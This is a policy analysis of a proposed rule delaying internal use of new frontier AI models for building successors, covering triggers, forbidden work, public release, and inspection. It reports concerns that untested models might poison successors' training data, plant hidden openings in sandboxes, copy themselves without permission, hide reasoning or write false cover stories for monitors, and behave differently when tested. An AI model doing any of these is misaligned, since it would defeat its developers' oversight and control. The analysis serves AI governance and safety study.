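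The rule applies to a whole family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints, at any stage of training, is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Every checkpoint in that family then needs its own filing and its own wait, even if it barely differs from the one before. Wang also sets a minimum level of capability so that the rule does not cover large numbers of harmless models.

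Training can continue during the wait because Wang does not count further training of a checkpoint's own weights as internal use. She considered having the wait also block training of the next checkpoint, but thought developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing. Researchers would also keep finding better methods during the halt, which could cause a sudden jump in capability once training resumed.

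In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for use only against a specific incident. In Wang's example, a model is already causing damage, and its developer has just trained a patched model that could counter it. The legislature or a standards body would then confirm or revoke the release within a set time.

A developer that claimed a model was exempt and later found that it was not would face a penalty, which Wang leaves undecided. Penalizing developers for mistakes they find themselves gives them a reason not to look. A law could be lenient with a developer that tested properly and reported its mistake at once, and reserve heavy penalties for one that hid a result or skipped the tests.

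Which models must wait depends heavily on what counts as a family. If a developer can start a new family whenever it likes, it can exempt a small update from the rule by relabeling it. Kwon and Casper (2026) found a similar uncertainty in frontier AI regulations that governments had enacted or proposed in 2025. They found that even the regulations that explicitly cover internal deployment leave it unclear which modifications to a model bring it under the rules.

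### Dividing one large gain into small ones

If the law compares each new model with the one before it, a developer can avoid the wait by improving in small steps, even unintentionally. Ivanov reports that Epoch puts the frontier's progress at 16.6 points a year on its index. At that rate, a company that put a new model into use every three months would gain about 4 points each time, so a 5-point threshold would never make it wait. A developer that wanted to evade the rule could put successive checkpoints from one training run into use, each slightly better than the last.

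A cumulative test measures the gain since the last model that completed a wait, however many versions came in between. Wang's trigger already works this way. In the next example, the threshold is 5 points, the wait is 60 days, and the company's last model to complete a wait scored 160. Each new model belongs to a new family.

| Score of new model | Finished | Usable if compared with the previous model | Usable under the cumulative test |
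|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | 1 January | 1 January | 1 January |
| 168 | 1 April | 1 April | 31 May |
| 172 | 1 July | 1 July | 1 July |
| 176 | 1 October | 1 October | 30 November |

The model that scores 168 is only 4 points better than its predecessor but 8 points better than the last model that waited, so it has to wait too. On 31 May it becomes the new baseline, and the next model, only 4 points higher, does not have to wait. If these two models belonged to the same family, Wang's rule would hold the later one back until 30 August.

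Under the cumulative test, staff can therefore always use a new model that has not waited, as long as it scores less than 5 points above one that has. Lawmakers could narrow this gap by lowering the 5-point threshold, but if they set it below the index's measurement error, which models had to wait would depend on chance.

Compute thresholds have the same weakness unless the law adds up the compute used in each step. The final version of SB 1047 counted an existing model with further training as a new covered model only if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. On its face, the bill would have let a developer do four rounds of 10²⁵ operations, because each round was below the compute threshold.

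Engineers can make a model more capable without changing its weights, or the hash of those weights, by improving its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, written with reference to an agreement between countries such as the United States and China, would require developers to register scaffolds as well as all checkpoints with an independent body, without revealing their contents. For the wait, evaluators could score each model with its latest scaffold and count any gain from the scaffold towards the total.

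Lawmakers could also drop the word "significantly" and require the wait for every checkpoint above a minimum level of capability. Developers would then gain nothing by splitting an improvement into small steps, and nobody would have to measure the size of an improvement. But every small repair would also be delayed, which makes some provision for urgent fixes more important. Lifland's forecast is based on a rule closer to this one, so a law that exempted small improvements would probably slow AI research by less than he estimates.

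## Deciding which work is forbidden during the wait

Amodei's clause defines forbidden work by its purpose, barring any use of the waiting model "to enhance" future frontier models. It lists no exceptions. Pure safety research doesn't need one because it isn't capability research, but the clause doesn't exempt work that is both safety and capability research.

Anthropic worded its 14-day trial differently. In the passage Häggström quotes, the company says it will not use the new model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". "Aimed at" refers to what the staff intend, so the rule allows a safety project that happens to make the next model more capable. A judge could read the law's phrase "to enhance" as referring to either the intention or the result. Anthropic's rule also covers only "research", which may leave out routine engineering such as keeping a training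 run going, but it covers work on small future models as well as frontier ones.

Amodei has a reason to allow safety and security work during the wait. He expects AI systems to be "among our best tools for defending against" other AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. Lifland is less hopeful and calls the companies' plans for speeding up safety research with AI "nebulous".

Forbidding work based on its purpose makes sense if the rule is only about speed. But an untested model might also corrupt its successor, even while working on safety. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, warns in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a misaligned model might try to poison the next one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, adds that rogue agents could leave hidden openings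 in the sandboxes (isolated computer environments) meant to contain the next generation. This danger depends on whether anything the waiting model made ends up in its successor or in the systems around it.

### Work that goes into the next model

Training code is the easiest case, because a model still in its waiting period that writes the software to train the next frontier model is helping to build its successor. A developer could reply that most of this code is routine and that the previous model could write it nearly as well, but then the ban does the developer little harm. Shared code is harder. If a safety researcher asks the waiting model to fix a bug in software that the pretraining team also uses, the fix helps both safety research and capability research.

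Amodei considers it unremarkable for AI to speed up the mathematical operations on chips, but the speedup can matter a good deal. Suppose one operation takes 60% of a training run's time, and the new model cuts that time by 20%. The whole run then takes 12% less time, so the same chips can do about 14% more training. The case for allowing this work is that many of the same operations also run finished models for customers, and making that service cheaper isn't capability research. A law could let the developer use the faster code to serve customers immediately, as long as the developer kept it out of frontier training until the wait ended.

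Data filtering can serve both safety and capability. The same filter might remove instructions for making pathogens, which is a safety measure, and badly written text, which makes the next model more capable. If the waiting model gives each document a single "quality" score, nobody can separate the two effects afterwards. A developer could ask for two filters and use only the one that removes dangerous material, but an untested model would still be selecting its successor's training data.

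An exception for producing another model's training data is hardest to justify when the data consists of worked solutions in mathematics or programming, because the next model learns the new model's skills directly. It is much easier to justify when the data consists of training examples for a misuse classifier. A stronger model could presumably write more varied examples of harmful requests. The law's clause would allow this, since a classifier is not a frontier model. The trial's wording, read literally, might forbid it, because a classifier is also an AI model and detecting harmful requests is its capability. Anthropic is very unlikely to have meant that, and a statute should avoid the same mistake.

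A waiting model that grades another model's answers is helping to train it if software uses the grades to adjust the other model's weights, but only helping to test it if people read the grades in a report. Some of that training would be for safety, such as marking down dishonest answers. But developers often combine several grades into one reward, so the waiting model's grades for honesty and for programming could both shape the other model through the same reward.

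Above all, the rule should cover choosing experiments. A model that did this well would bring full RSI much closer, and good advice could save more time than thousands of lines of code. But this work also leaves the least trace. The waiting model's whole contribution may be one sentence of advice, such as a suggestion to train on harder problems earlier. A researcher could say that a person still made the decision and that talking an idea over isn't using the model for research.

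### Work that stays outside it

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. During the wait, people can study the new model itself or use it to study another model. Only the first strictly requires the new model. Developers have good reason to want both, because looking inside a model may expose faults that it hides during tests. The objection to allowing this research is that engineers who learn which parts of a model do the reasoning may also find ways to strengthen those parts, or to make the model cheaper to run by removing parts that contribute nothing.

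Fixing security holes is the clearest candidate for an exception. Parekh reports that Anthropic has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that its models did much of the finding. Finding a hole two months later gives a thief two more months to steal the weights. The argument against an exception is Patel's hidden opening, since a model with permission to rewrite the company's defences is well placed to weaken them. It would be safer to let the waiting model find holes and have people or an older model write the repairs.

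Capability researchers also answer emails, summarise meetings and book travel. None of this is research, and a rule that stopped the new model from booking a flight would look petty. Any time the model saves may go into capability research, but the saving is probably small, since the previous model can also book flights. The main difficulty is that office work can turn into research. For example, a summary of a meeting about last week's failed experiments can easily end with a list of what to try next.

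A company could avoid judging each request by giving only safety and security staff access to the model during the wait. Anthropic already has restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Parekh, so it could keep other employees out. But dozens of its technical staff have already moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and over 100 more are following, including some of its most senior capability leads. They are useful for safety research, and they also know which findings would help their old teams.

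### Why safety methods also make models more useful

Sorting tasks gets harder still because a good safety method often makes a model more capable in practice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer, began as alignment research. In 2022 OpenAI used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a version trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original with 175 billion. The method achieved its aim of making the model easier to direct, which also made it a better product.

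Improving reliability has the same double effect. Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to finish a job and gets each step right 99% of the time. If one error ruins the job, it finishes about 61% of its jobs. A safety team that cut the per-step error rate from 1% to 0.2% would make the agent less likely to delete the wrong file and raise its success rate to about 90%. If the agent's job is capability research, the safety team's work would speed up that research.

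Some safety research, such as finding a model's faults, guarding its weights or teaching it to refuse dangerous requests, does not make the model more capable. The same is mostly true of better monitoring, although a company that trusts its monitors may hand more of its research to AI agents.

A method that improves both safety and general ability could be classified by measuring its effects. The developer would train two small models, one with the method and one without, and compare them on tests of each. If safety improves a lot and ability barely changes, the method would count as safety research. This is slow, though, and results from small models may not hold for large ones. Asking researchers about their purpose is quicker, but a researcher can honestly want a model to be both safer and more useful, and a dishonest one can call any project safety research.

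Where the output goes is easier to establish, because a file either went into the successor's training or didn't. But banning everything that reaches the successor would defeat the point of the wait, because people look for faults in model B largely to keep them out of model C.

A better rule might let staff use anything they learn from testing B when they design C, including the discovery that B cheated because its grader was faulty. It would bar them from putting code, data or grades that B produced into C until the wait is over, even for safety reasons. The rule would still allow some capability gains, since training with a repaired grader also makes a model more able, but repairing the grader seems worth that.

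How much work a team loses by not using B's output during the wait depends on how far B is ahead of model A, its predecessor. If B would make a safety team 10% more productive than A does, the team loses six days of work over a 60-day wait. If B would make the team twice as productive, it loses 60 days of work. The same calculation applies to capability teams. So if B is only slightly better than A, the wait slows capability research very little, but a strict ban also does little harm to safety research. An exception for AI-assisted safety research is worth most when the new model is a large advance, which is also when people know least about what it might do.

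### Indirect routes

A developer could obey the rule every day of the wait and still get much of what the rule is supposed to delay.

The simplest way to get around the wait is to stockpile. For example, a safety team could have B write 100,000 programming problems during the wait to test older models for cheating, and the developer could add them to C's training data on day 61. Under Amodei's wording, the staff would have broken the law if they planned this from the start, but probably not if they only thought of it on day 61. An outsider would struggle to tell which had happened. A statute could permanently bar developers from using material B made during the wait in frontier training. This would be a fairly small burden on an honest developer, because B could write a fresh set after day 60.

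A developer could also train an older model on B's outputs, a technique called distillation. This can pass on some of a strong model's skill for much less computation than the strong model took to train. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether distillation could help companies with few chips keep up with the frontier. It reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. Rivals usually have to distil from whatever answers they can buy, but B's own developer can collect as many as it likes, along with the reasoning behind them.

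If A is still close to the frontier, the improved A is arguably a "future frontier AI model", and the clause already forbids using B to improve it. But the clause seems to permit using B to train a small specialist model to write fast chip code. The specialist could then work on C, so B would have indirectly helped to build its successor.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and a co-author, 2026) offers a definition that would help with this. A lag of X months can mean that AI research may use only models at least X months old, or that it may use only models no more capable than those the company had trained X months ago. Under the second version, suppose the lag is two months and the company's best model on 1 January scores 160 on some index. On 1 March its researchers may use any model that scores up to 160, whatever its age and whatever it learned from. An older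 model that has learned enough from B to score 165 is over the limit.

This version would also let a developer immediately replace a faulty model with a repaired one, provided the repair did not push the score over the limit. However, the repaired model would then be used without its own testing period. Another weakness is that a specialist model that was very good at chip code but poor at everything else would still get a low overall score. Lawmakers could address this by counting any model trained on B's outputs as part of B's family, so that it could not do capability research until B could.

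Finally, if the public can already use B, a customer could use it to build a rival frontier model. Lifland and his co-author distinguish an internal-only lag, which applies only inside the company that built the model, from a uniform lag, which also applies to outside users. Under an internal-only lag, OpenAI and Anthropic could each rent the other's newest model for capability research while waiting to use their own, so each would lose very little time.

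Patel suggests that released models might refuse to do frontier machine-learning research, so that adversaries could not use them to build successors while American companies wait. A model would have to draw the same line between safety and capability, but with less information, because it has no way to check what a stranger will do with the answer. It might refuse to help a university student with a harmless project. A rival could get around the refusals by splitting its project into requests that each look innocent, such as speeding up one matrix multiplication. Since few companies train frontier models, it would be simpler to ban those companies by law from using anyone's model during its wait, and to rely on refusals for developers abroad.

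### Three forms of the prohibition

A legislature could write the prohibition in at least three ways. It could bar a list of uses, bar everything except a list of uses, or bar all internal use except safety testing, as Wang proposes. The table shows how each form would treat the nine tasks if the list of barred uses covered writing code, producing or filtering data, grading answers and choosing experiments for frontier training, and the list of permitted uses covered safety testing, safety research and security work.

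| Task for the waiting model | Bar listed uses | Bar all but listed uses | Bar all but safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing training code | Barred | Barred, with disputes over code that safety teams share | Barred |
| Speeding up chip operations | Disputed if the code also serves customers | Barred | Barred |
| Filtering data | Barred | Disputed if the filter removes dangerous material | Barred |
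| Producing training data | Barred for frontier models, allowed for classifiers | Disputed if the data teaches safe behaviour | Barred |
| Grading answers | Barred if the grades adjust weights | Disputed if the grades reward safe behaviour | Barred |
| Choosing experiments | Barred | Allowed for safety experiments | Barred |
| Interpretability research | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed only as a test of the waiting model |
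| Fixing security holes | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Office work | Allowed | Barred | Barred |

Barring only listed uses blocks the least safety research, because anything the drafters forgot to list stays legal. That also makes it the easiest kind of ban to evade. If the list bars the waiting model from writing training code, a developer could have that model write detailed instructions for an older model, which would then write the code. An agency would have to keep adding to the list, each time after somebody had already exploited a gap.

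If the law instead bars everything except listed uses, a new technique is illegal until an agency permits it. Most disputes would then be about what counts as "safety research", and developers would have reason to stretch the term. Useful safety research that nobody thought to list would also have to stop until approved. The person who approves it should not be in charge of the next training run. An embedded evaluator might do it, if the law required an answer within a few days, since a slow answer would use up much of a 60-day wait.

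Wang's form leaves the least room for dispute, and it fits Apollo Research's concern that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise during internal deployment. A misaligned model might, for example, start running copies of itself inside the company without permission. It could try that as easily during a security job as during capability research, so a rule that only restricts what the model is used for gives no protection. The drawback of Wang's form is that the company can't use the new model for anything except testing that model. If a company finished a new frontier model every 120 days, a 60-day wait would leave its safety and security teams using the previous model half the time, and a 14-day wait about 12% of the time.

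Even this form needs a careful definition of "safety testing". A developer could have the waiting model speed up a chip operation, call the work a test of dangerous capabilities, and keep the code. The law would have to make developers discard any useful work a test produced. Wang's exemption for further training also needs a limit. A model already learns from its own attempts during reinforcement learning, and developers could easily go further and have it write its own exercises and mark its own answers. The exemption should probably exclude that, because otherwise the model could be used to build a better version of itself during the wait.

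The best form depends on what the wait is for. If lawmakers only want to slow the loop, they can bar all but listed uses, which still allows the safety research. If they also doubt that the new model is safe to use inside the company, they need something closer to Wang's form, at least at first. They could combine the two by allowing only testing for the first 20 days, then the listed safety and security work for the other 40. Testing should find most of the quickly detectable faults before the model works on the company's defences.

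## Whether the public should have the model during the wait

Amodei's clause would let a developer release its new model during the wait but would not require it to. The wait could pass without anyone outside the company, apart from its evaluators, using the model. On 2 December 2026, two days after the essay, Patel called the waiting period a good idea and proposed an amendment that would bar developers from using a model to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days.

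### Two rules that tie research to release

Patel thinks companies should take the time to make a new model honest and to build safeguards against its use for bioweapons or cyberattacks before releasing it. Releasing a version with extra safeguards would apparently count as releasing the model. In his example, Anthropic could not use its Mythos model for AI research unless it had also released Fable, the public version.

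Brinton had proposed a simpler rule on 24 November: companies could use only publicly released models for internal research. The rule sets no fixed wait, so staff could start using a model the day it came out. Read literally, it would also keep unreleased models out of safety research. Brinton concedes that it would not slow AI enough by itself, but he thinks it is clear, would not cripple the companies' revenue and would let the United States keep its lead over China.

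Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January 2027 and the law sets a 90-day wait. The table gives the first day the model could help build its successor.

| Rule | Released 1 March | Released 1 May | Never released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's clause | 1 April | 1 April | 1 April |
| Brinton's rule | 1 March | 1 May | Never |
| Patel's amendment | 30 May | 30 July | Never |

### How far in-house models are ahead

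Brinton estimated the gap at about 5 points on Anthropic's capability index, using a chart in METR's assessment of the company. The chart dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it. He compared the best model inside the company with the best one outside for each day from late February, when staff got an early version of Mythos, to late September, and averaged the differences. The average rises to 5.4 if he allows for the period when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable.

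Five points is a noticeable difference. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that only 4 points separated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the third-placed model on Epoch AI's own index, though that index may not have quite the same scale. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads the recent trend on the chart as 29 points a year, and at that pace 5 points take about nine weeks. But two of the internal models beat public models with the same dates by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress.

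The estimate covers one company over seven months. That period began just as a much stronger model became available inside the company, which may push the average up. On the other hand, a small team may have had each model before most employees did.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, gives a more alarming picture. Her report of 24 November draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told her that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, which were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some staff wanted to keep future frontier models in-house for good, and others wanted to stop training them. "Far more powerful" sounds like a larger gap than nine weeks of progress, but Brinton's figures end two months before Mills's report, and an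 average over many benchmarks can hide a large gain in one skill. Her sources may also have been describing models that most employees had never used.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* on 30 November that Anthropic was pausing general releases. This is likely to widen the gap for a while between the models staff can use and those the public can use, because the pause itself doesn't stop staff from using the unreleased models.

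Patel expects the gap to grow even without such pauses. If AI progress doubled in speed, the same nine weeks would mean a gap of 10 points instead of 5. Releasing a model also takes a lot of work that AI research doesn't need, such as legal checks, arrangements with cloud companies, and training in skills like designing slides. And companies may fear a public backlash once each release threatens another group of jobs.

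The rewards for releasing may shrink too. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes with approval a passage in which Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all use of Claude, up from under 10% in the first half of the year. The letter also estimates that over 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. These are an investor's figures, but if they are roughly right, Anthropic already relies on its newest models for research more than the public would guess from its products.

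There have been long gaps before, though. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. A model can now improve more in that time than it could then.

### What public use would add

Patel expects four benefits from his amendment, beginning with alignment. Developers would find out how a model behaves in ordinary use and could correct it before it helped build another model. Wide use would also expose rare faults that testers are likely to miss. If a model does something dangerous once in a million tasks, testers who run 30,000 tasks have about a 3% chance of seeing it. A public that gives the model 10 million tasks a day would trigger the fault about ten times daily. Because the public's tasks are real, they could also expose a model that behaves well when it recognises a test but badly otherwise.

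Public use would reveal a problem only if somebody noticed it. A user whom the model has deceived won't report the deception, so detection would depend heavily on the company's monitoring. Users would also see little of how the model behaves in AI research, particularly if it refused to do frontier machine-learning work for them, as Patel suggests it might.

The public may not be using the same model. When Fable 5 returned to service on 1 July, Anthropic had added a safety classifier that sent anything related to security to a different model. *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026) describes a debugging benchmark on which Fable's score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, mainly because only three of the twelve tasks reached Fable. Ninety days of such use would reveal little about how Fable itself handles security work.

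The public also runs AIs on a much smaller scale than the companies do. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the computing power that companies devote to their AIs at "like 10,000x" what the public has. The figure is loose, but people outside the companies mostly run one or a few agents, so they could easily miss a fault that appears only when hundreds work together.

Releasing the model during the wait would also show the public and governments what AI can do. At present they learn about the best models mainly from announcements. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Companies could instead publish more of what they know, which would inform people without giving criminals the model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't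 make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could check, and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments. But a company can redact a report, as Anthropic did with much of METR's, and so withhold what millions of users would see for themselves.

Patel also wants to keep the leading company from gathering too much power. If only its staff could use the best AI, they would have an advantage over every other business and perhaps over the government. The amendment would let others share that advantage for 90 days before the company could build on it, though only in part, because they have less computing power.

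The last benefit he expects is a less intense race. Brinton also thinks the lag in releases intensifies the race unnecessarily. A company that can't see its rivals' best models may assume they are far ahead and hurry, and regular releases would let it check. But those releases might also intensify the race by helping weaker companies catch up, so this is probably the least certain of the four benefits.

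### Too risky to release, too risky for research

Patel's main argument doesn't depend on these benefits. If a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to let the public use a model, he reasons, it should trust them even less when the model is building its own successor. He compares such a company to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby. He also claims that the problems a company must solve before a release are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model do this research. For instance, monitors that miss a model helping to make a bioweapon can't be relied on to notice a swarm of agents poisoning training data.

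Whether this follows depends on why the company held the model back. Suppose a model does exactly what its user wants and has no aims of its own. Releasing it to the public would be reckless because some users would ask for a pathogen. Honest researchers could still use it safely, since they wouldn't ask for one and the model wouldn't sabotage their work. In that case, the bioweapon problem isn't part of the research problem, and the claim about subsets fails.

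A public release can also fail to expose an unsafe model. A model might refuse every dangerous request for 90 days and still slip a bias into its successor's training data afterward. AdamYedidia, who thinks the amendment is a big improvement, similarly doubts how much a trouble-free release would prove.

Patel's argument is stronger when the company's doubts concern the model itself. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. A company that withheld a model for that reason should not let it write training code. The stated purpose of Anthropic's pause in general releases, however, is to improve the misuse classifiers, so the pause is not in itself evidence that the models are unfit for research.

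As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that in many cases companies have not deployed safeguards internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). The amendment wouldn't correct this unless it also required staff to use the model with the same safeguards as the public. Otherwise a company could release a model with its classifiers on, wait 90 days, and then run it for research with them off.

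### Criminals, rivals and haste

Releasing the model during the wait would add dangers that keeping it private avoids. According to Millar's *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (2026), Anthropic reported in September that people had repeatedly got round its safeguards to attempt, and often carry out, cyberattacks, misinformation campaigns and other abuses. A more capable model would presumably be more useful to such people.

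A company can withdraw a model that it offers through its own service, as Anthropic did with Fable, but it can't withdraw published weights. Amodei has argued that developers who release weights can no longer revoke access or update safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The amendment should therefore not require anyone to publish weights.

The amendment would also put a developer in the odd position of being barred for 90 days from using its own model for capability research while every customer could. A foreign rival outside the reach of American law could train on the model's answers from the first day. Under Amodei's clause, a developer can protect itself by keeping the model private until the wait ends.

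The amendment would tempt companies to rush their safeguards, leaders more than followers, because leaders have the most research time to lose. At present a company can spend months on safeguards while its staff keep using the model. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. Under the amendment, Anthropic could not have used Mythos in its capability research during those four months or for another 90 days, a delay of seven months. An agency with the power to block unsafe releases, which is also part of Amodei's outline, could counter the temptation to rush, but only if it could judge the safeguards well.

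### Release to vetted users

A law could reduce the danger by treating use by a vetted group as a release. Anthropic tried something similar on 7 April, when it announced that only selected companies could use the preview of Mythos, under a programme called Project Glasswing. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank on the first list. Within days, according to *Release tension* (2026), directors of an Asian bank were pressing their chief executive about how to join.

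A vetted group might find rare faults nearly as well as the public, because the number of tasks matters more than the number of people. If 1,000 organisations each gave the model 1,000 tasks a day, a fault that occurs once in a million tasks would appear about 90 times in 90 days. These users could also try the model on security work or even AI research, which a public version might refuse. But they would use it in fewer unusual ways than the public would, and some faults appear only under unusual use.

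The other benefits would shrink more. Most people would still not see what the model could do, and the chosen companies would gain an advantage over their competitors. A developer that picked its own testers could also pick friendly ones. It would be better if an agency chose the testers, included universities and government bodies as well as businesses, and banned contracts that stop testers from publishing the faults they find.

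Mills reports a more restrictive idea, in which companies keep their most capable models internal and give outsiders access through products for fields such as science and mathematics. Users of a mathematics product would learn a good deal about the model's mathematical ability but very little about how it behaves as an agent on a company's computers.

### A model that is never released

Under Amodei's clause, a company could keep a model secret forever and still use it to build successors once the wait ended. Patel's amendment would ban that use for as long as the model stayed secret. Companies would then lose most of the research advantage of keeping their best models in-house.

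Deciding that a model is too dangerous to release would not stop a company's research. Suppose it has released model A but withholds model B. Its staff could study B and use A to help build model C. If C were safe enough to release, it could help with model D 90 days later, and B would have been skipped. But if no later model were ever fit for release, the AI doing the research would remain at A's level, however long the company waited.

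That outcome is sensible if B is deceptive, but harsh if B's only fault is that criminals could misuse it. In the second case, an agency could make an exception and let B do capability research after 90 days of use by vetted outsiders, provided that evaluators inside the company had found no sign that B was hiding its reasoning or tampering with its work. The company would have to prove that misuse was the only problem, because it would have a strong incentive to claim this.

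The law would also have to define release by actual use. Otherwise a company could offer B to the public at a price nobody would pay, wait 90 days, and then use it to help build C.

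## Checking compliance and writing the rule into US law

Amodei's clause lets a "qualified agency" change the wait only by lengthening it. His outline would also let the government block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants such decisions to be "subject to a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted by Lifland).

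Lifland doubts anyone can avoid contested judgement calls, given how little people know about assessing these risks. He still supports the power because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work. Parekh thinks this power and Amodei's fifth principle together amount to "something close to a license to train", which he calls the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

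### What the drafters would have to add

Neither sentence names the agency, sets a penalty or includes a way for a company to appeal. The clause on the wait also leaves unclear whether the agency could lengthen that period for one model or only for every developer at once.

Lengthening the wait for everyone would mean changing a general rule. American agencies normally publish a draft of such a change and invite comments, which usually takes months, so a 60-day wait could end before the agency finished extending it. Lengthening the wait for a single model would be quicker, but an agency could use that power against a company it disliked.

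Appeals also have a timing problem. If a court suspended an extension of the wait while it heard the case, the developer could start using the model to build its successor, and nobody could undo the model's contribution. If the court left the extension in force, the extra days might run out before it ruled. Congress could require a ruling within a set time, such as two weeks, and prohibit that use of the model until then.

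Anthropic has already been through something similar. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on its Fable and Mythos models, which cut off public access to them. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) reports that another company had found a way around Fable's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Fable was back in service after 19 days, probably less time than an ordinary appeal would have taken.

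An executive order issued ten days before the export controls had stated that it did not create mandatory licensing of AI models. Later in June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the president now controls releases without clear authority from Congress. The think tank wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, but with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The same safeguards would suit an order lengthening the wait for one model.

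The Commerce Department is also a likely candidate for the agency. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that in October Politico obtained Anthropic's confidential draft of an AI safety bill, which would effectively make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Commerce could not use this power to enforce the wait, which would apply to every significantly better model, including harmless ones.

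### How an inspection would go

Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" promises to slow down is premature, partly because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. The wait avoids much of this difficulty, because an inspector can find out whether staff used model B to write training code on 10 April without knowing how dangerous B is.

Before that, the inspector has to learn that B exists. Amodei's first principle would have developers assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, so the law could make them notify the agency at the same time. A pretraining run would be hard to hide from someone inside the company, because it occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the software that assigns chips to jobs records it. A round of reinforcement learning on an existing model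 can be much smaller, and it might look like an ordinary experiment even if it made the model far more capable. The inspector would then probably hear of it only from staff.

The inspector works out B's age from the date the developer filed B's hash. That is enough if the wait starts at filing. If the wait starts at the end of training and the developer filed late, the inspector also needs the training records, and the developer has a reason to claim that training ended early.

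The filed hash may not match the model in use. Companies often run a compressed copy of a model, with less precise weights, because it costs less. The copy behaves almost like the original but has a different hash, so an inspector checking the servers would find a model with no filing. Developers would have to file a hash for each copy they ran and let an evaluator confirm that it was a copy of B.

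Access permissions show who can use B. If nobody on the pretraining team has permission, most careless breaches can't happen. But a safety researcher with permission can pass B's answers to a colleague. Some accounts belong to programs, and one program may send requests from dozens of teams to B, so the records must show who made each request. An AI agent might also use B for forbidden work without anyone asking it to, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The law should hold the developer responsible in that case too, or companies would have little reason to control their agents.

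Usage logs, which record what people and programs asked B to do, are the best evidence of what B was used for. If 1% of B's sessions were forbidden research, an inspector who read 1,000 sessions chosen at random would almost certainly find some. If only one session in 10,000 was forbidden, the chance would be about 10%. Software could search all the logs and pass suspicious sessions to a person, but this would be much less helpful for finding a single sentence of advice about which experiment to run than for finding forbidden code.

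A developer could also leave sessions out of the logs. The inspector can check for this by comparing the logs with the computing power B used. If the chips running B were busy for 10,000 hours in a week and the logged sessions account for 7,000, the developer has to explain the other 3,000.

Interviews can reveal violations that aren't recorded in the logs. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a related rule, a limit on how much computing power a company may spend on AI research. It suggests that interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify compliance if the penalties were harsh. A large breach of the wait would similarly involve many people, any of whom might talk, but a researcher could privately ask B for one idea without anyone else knowing.

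Once the inspector knows what B did, somebody has to decide whether the law allowed it. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise when a model is helping with AI research. It is much less hopeful that they could tell safety research from capability research, because companies know more than the regulator and most projects probably mix the two. One remedy it suggests is requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that passed off capability research as safety research would then reveal it to competitors. But safety teams might avoid the company's newest methods for fear of leaking them, which would make their research less useful.

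### Making a breach costly

A fine has to be larger than the company's gain from breaking the rule, because the company may not expect to be caught. If the gain is *G* dollars and the chance of being caught is *p*, a fine of more than *G* / *p* deters a company that cares only about money. Suppose a company values a two-month head start at $500 million and thinks it has a one in four chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $2 billion. If better inspections raised the chance to one in two, that threshold would fall to $1 billion.

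The agency could instead take away the company's head start. If it found that model B had written training code for model C during B's wait, it could add three days to C's wait for every day of forbidden use. In a close race, the delay would hurt the company more than a fine, and it would give testers more time with a model that B might have corrupted. Making the company retrain C without B's code would undo more of the breach, but it could be enormously expensive, and the researchers would still remember what they had learned from B.

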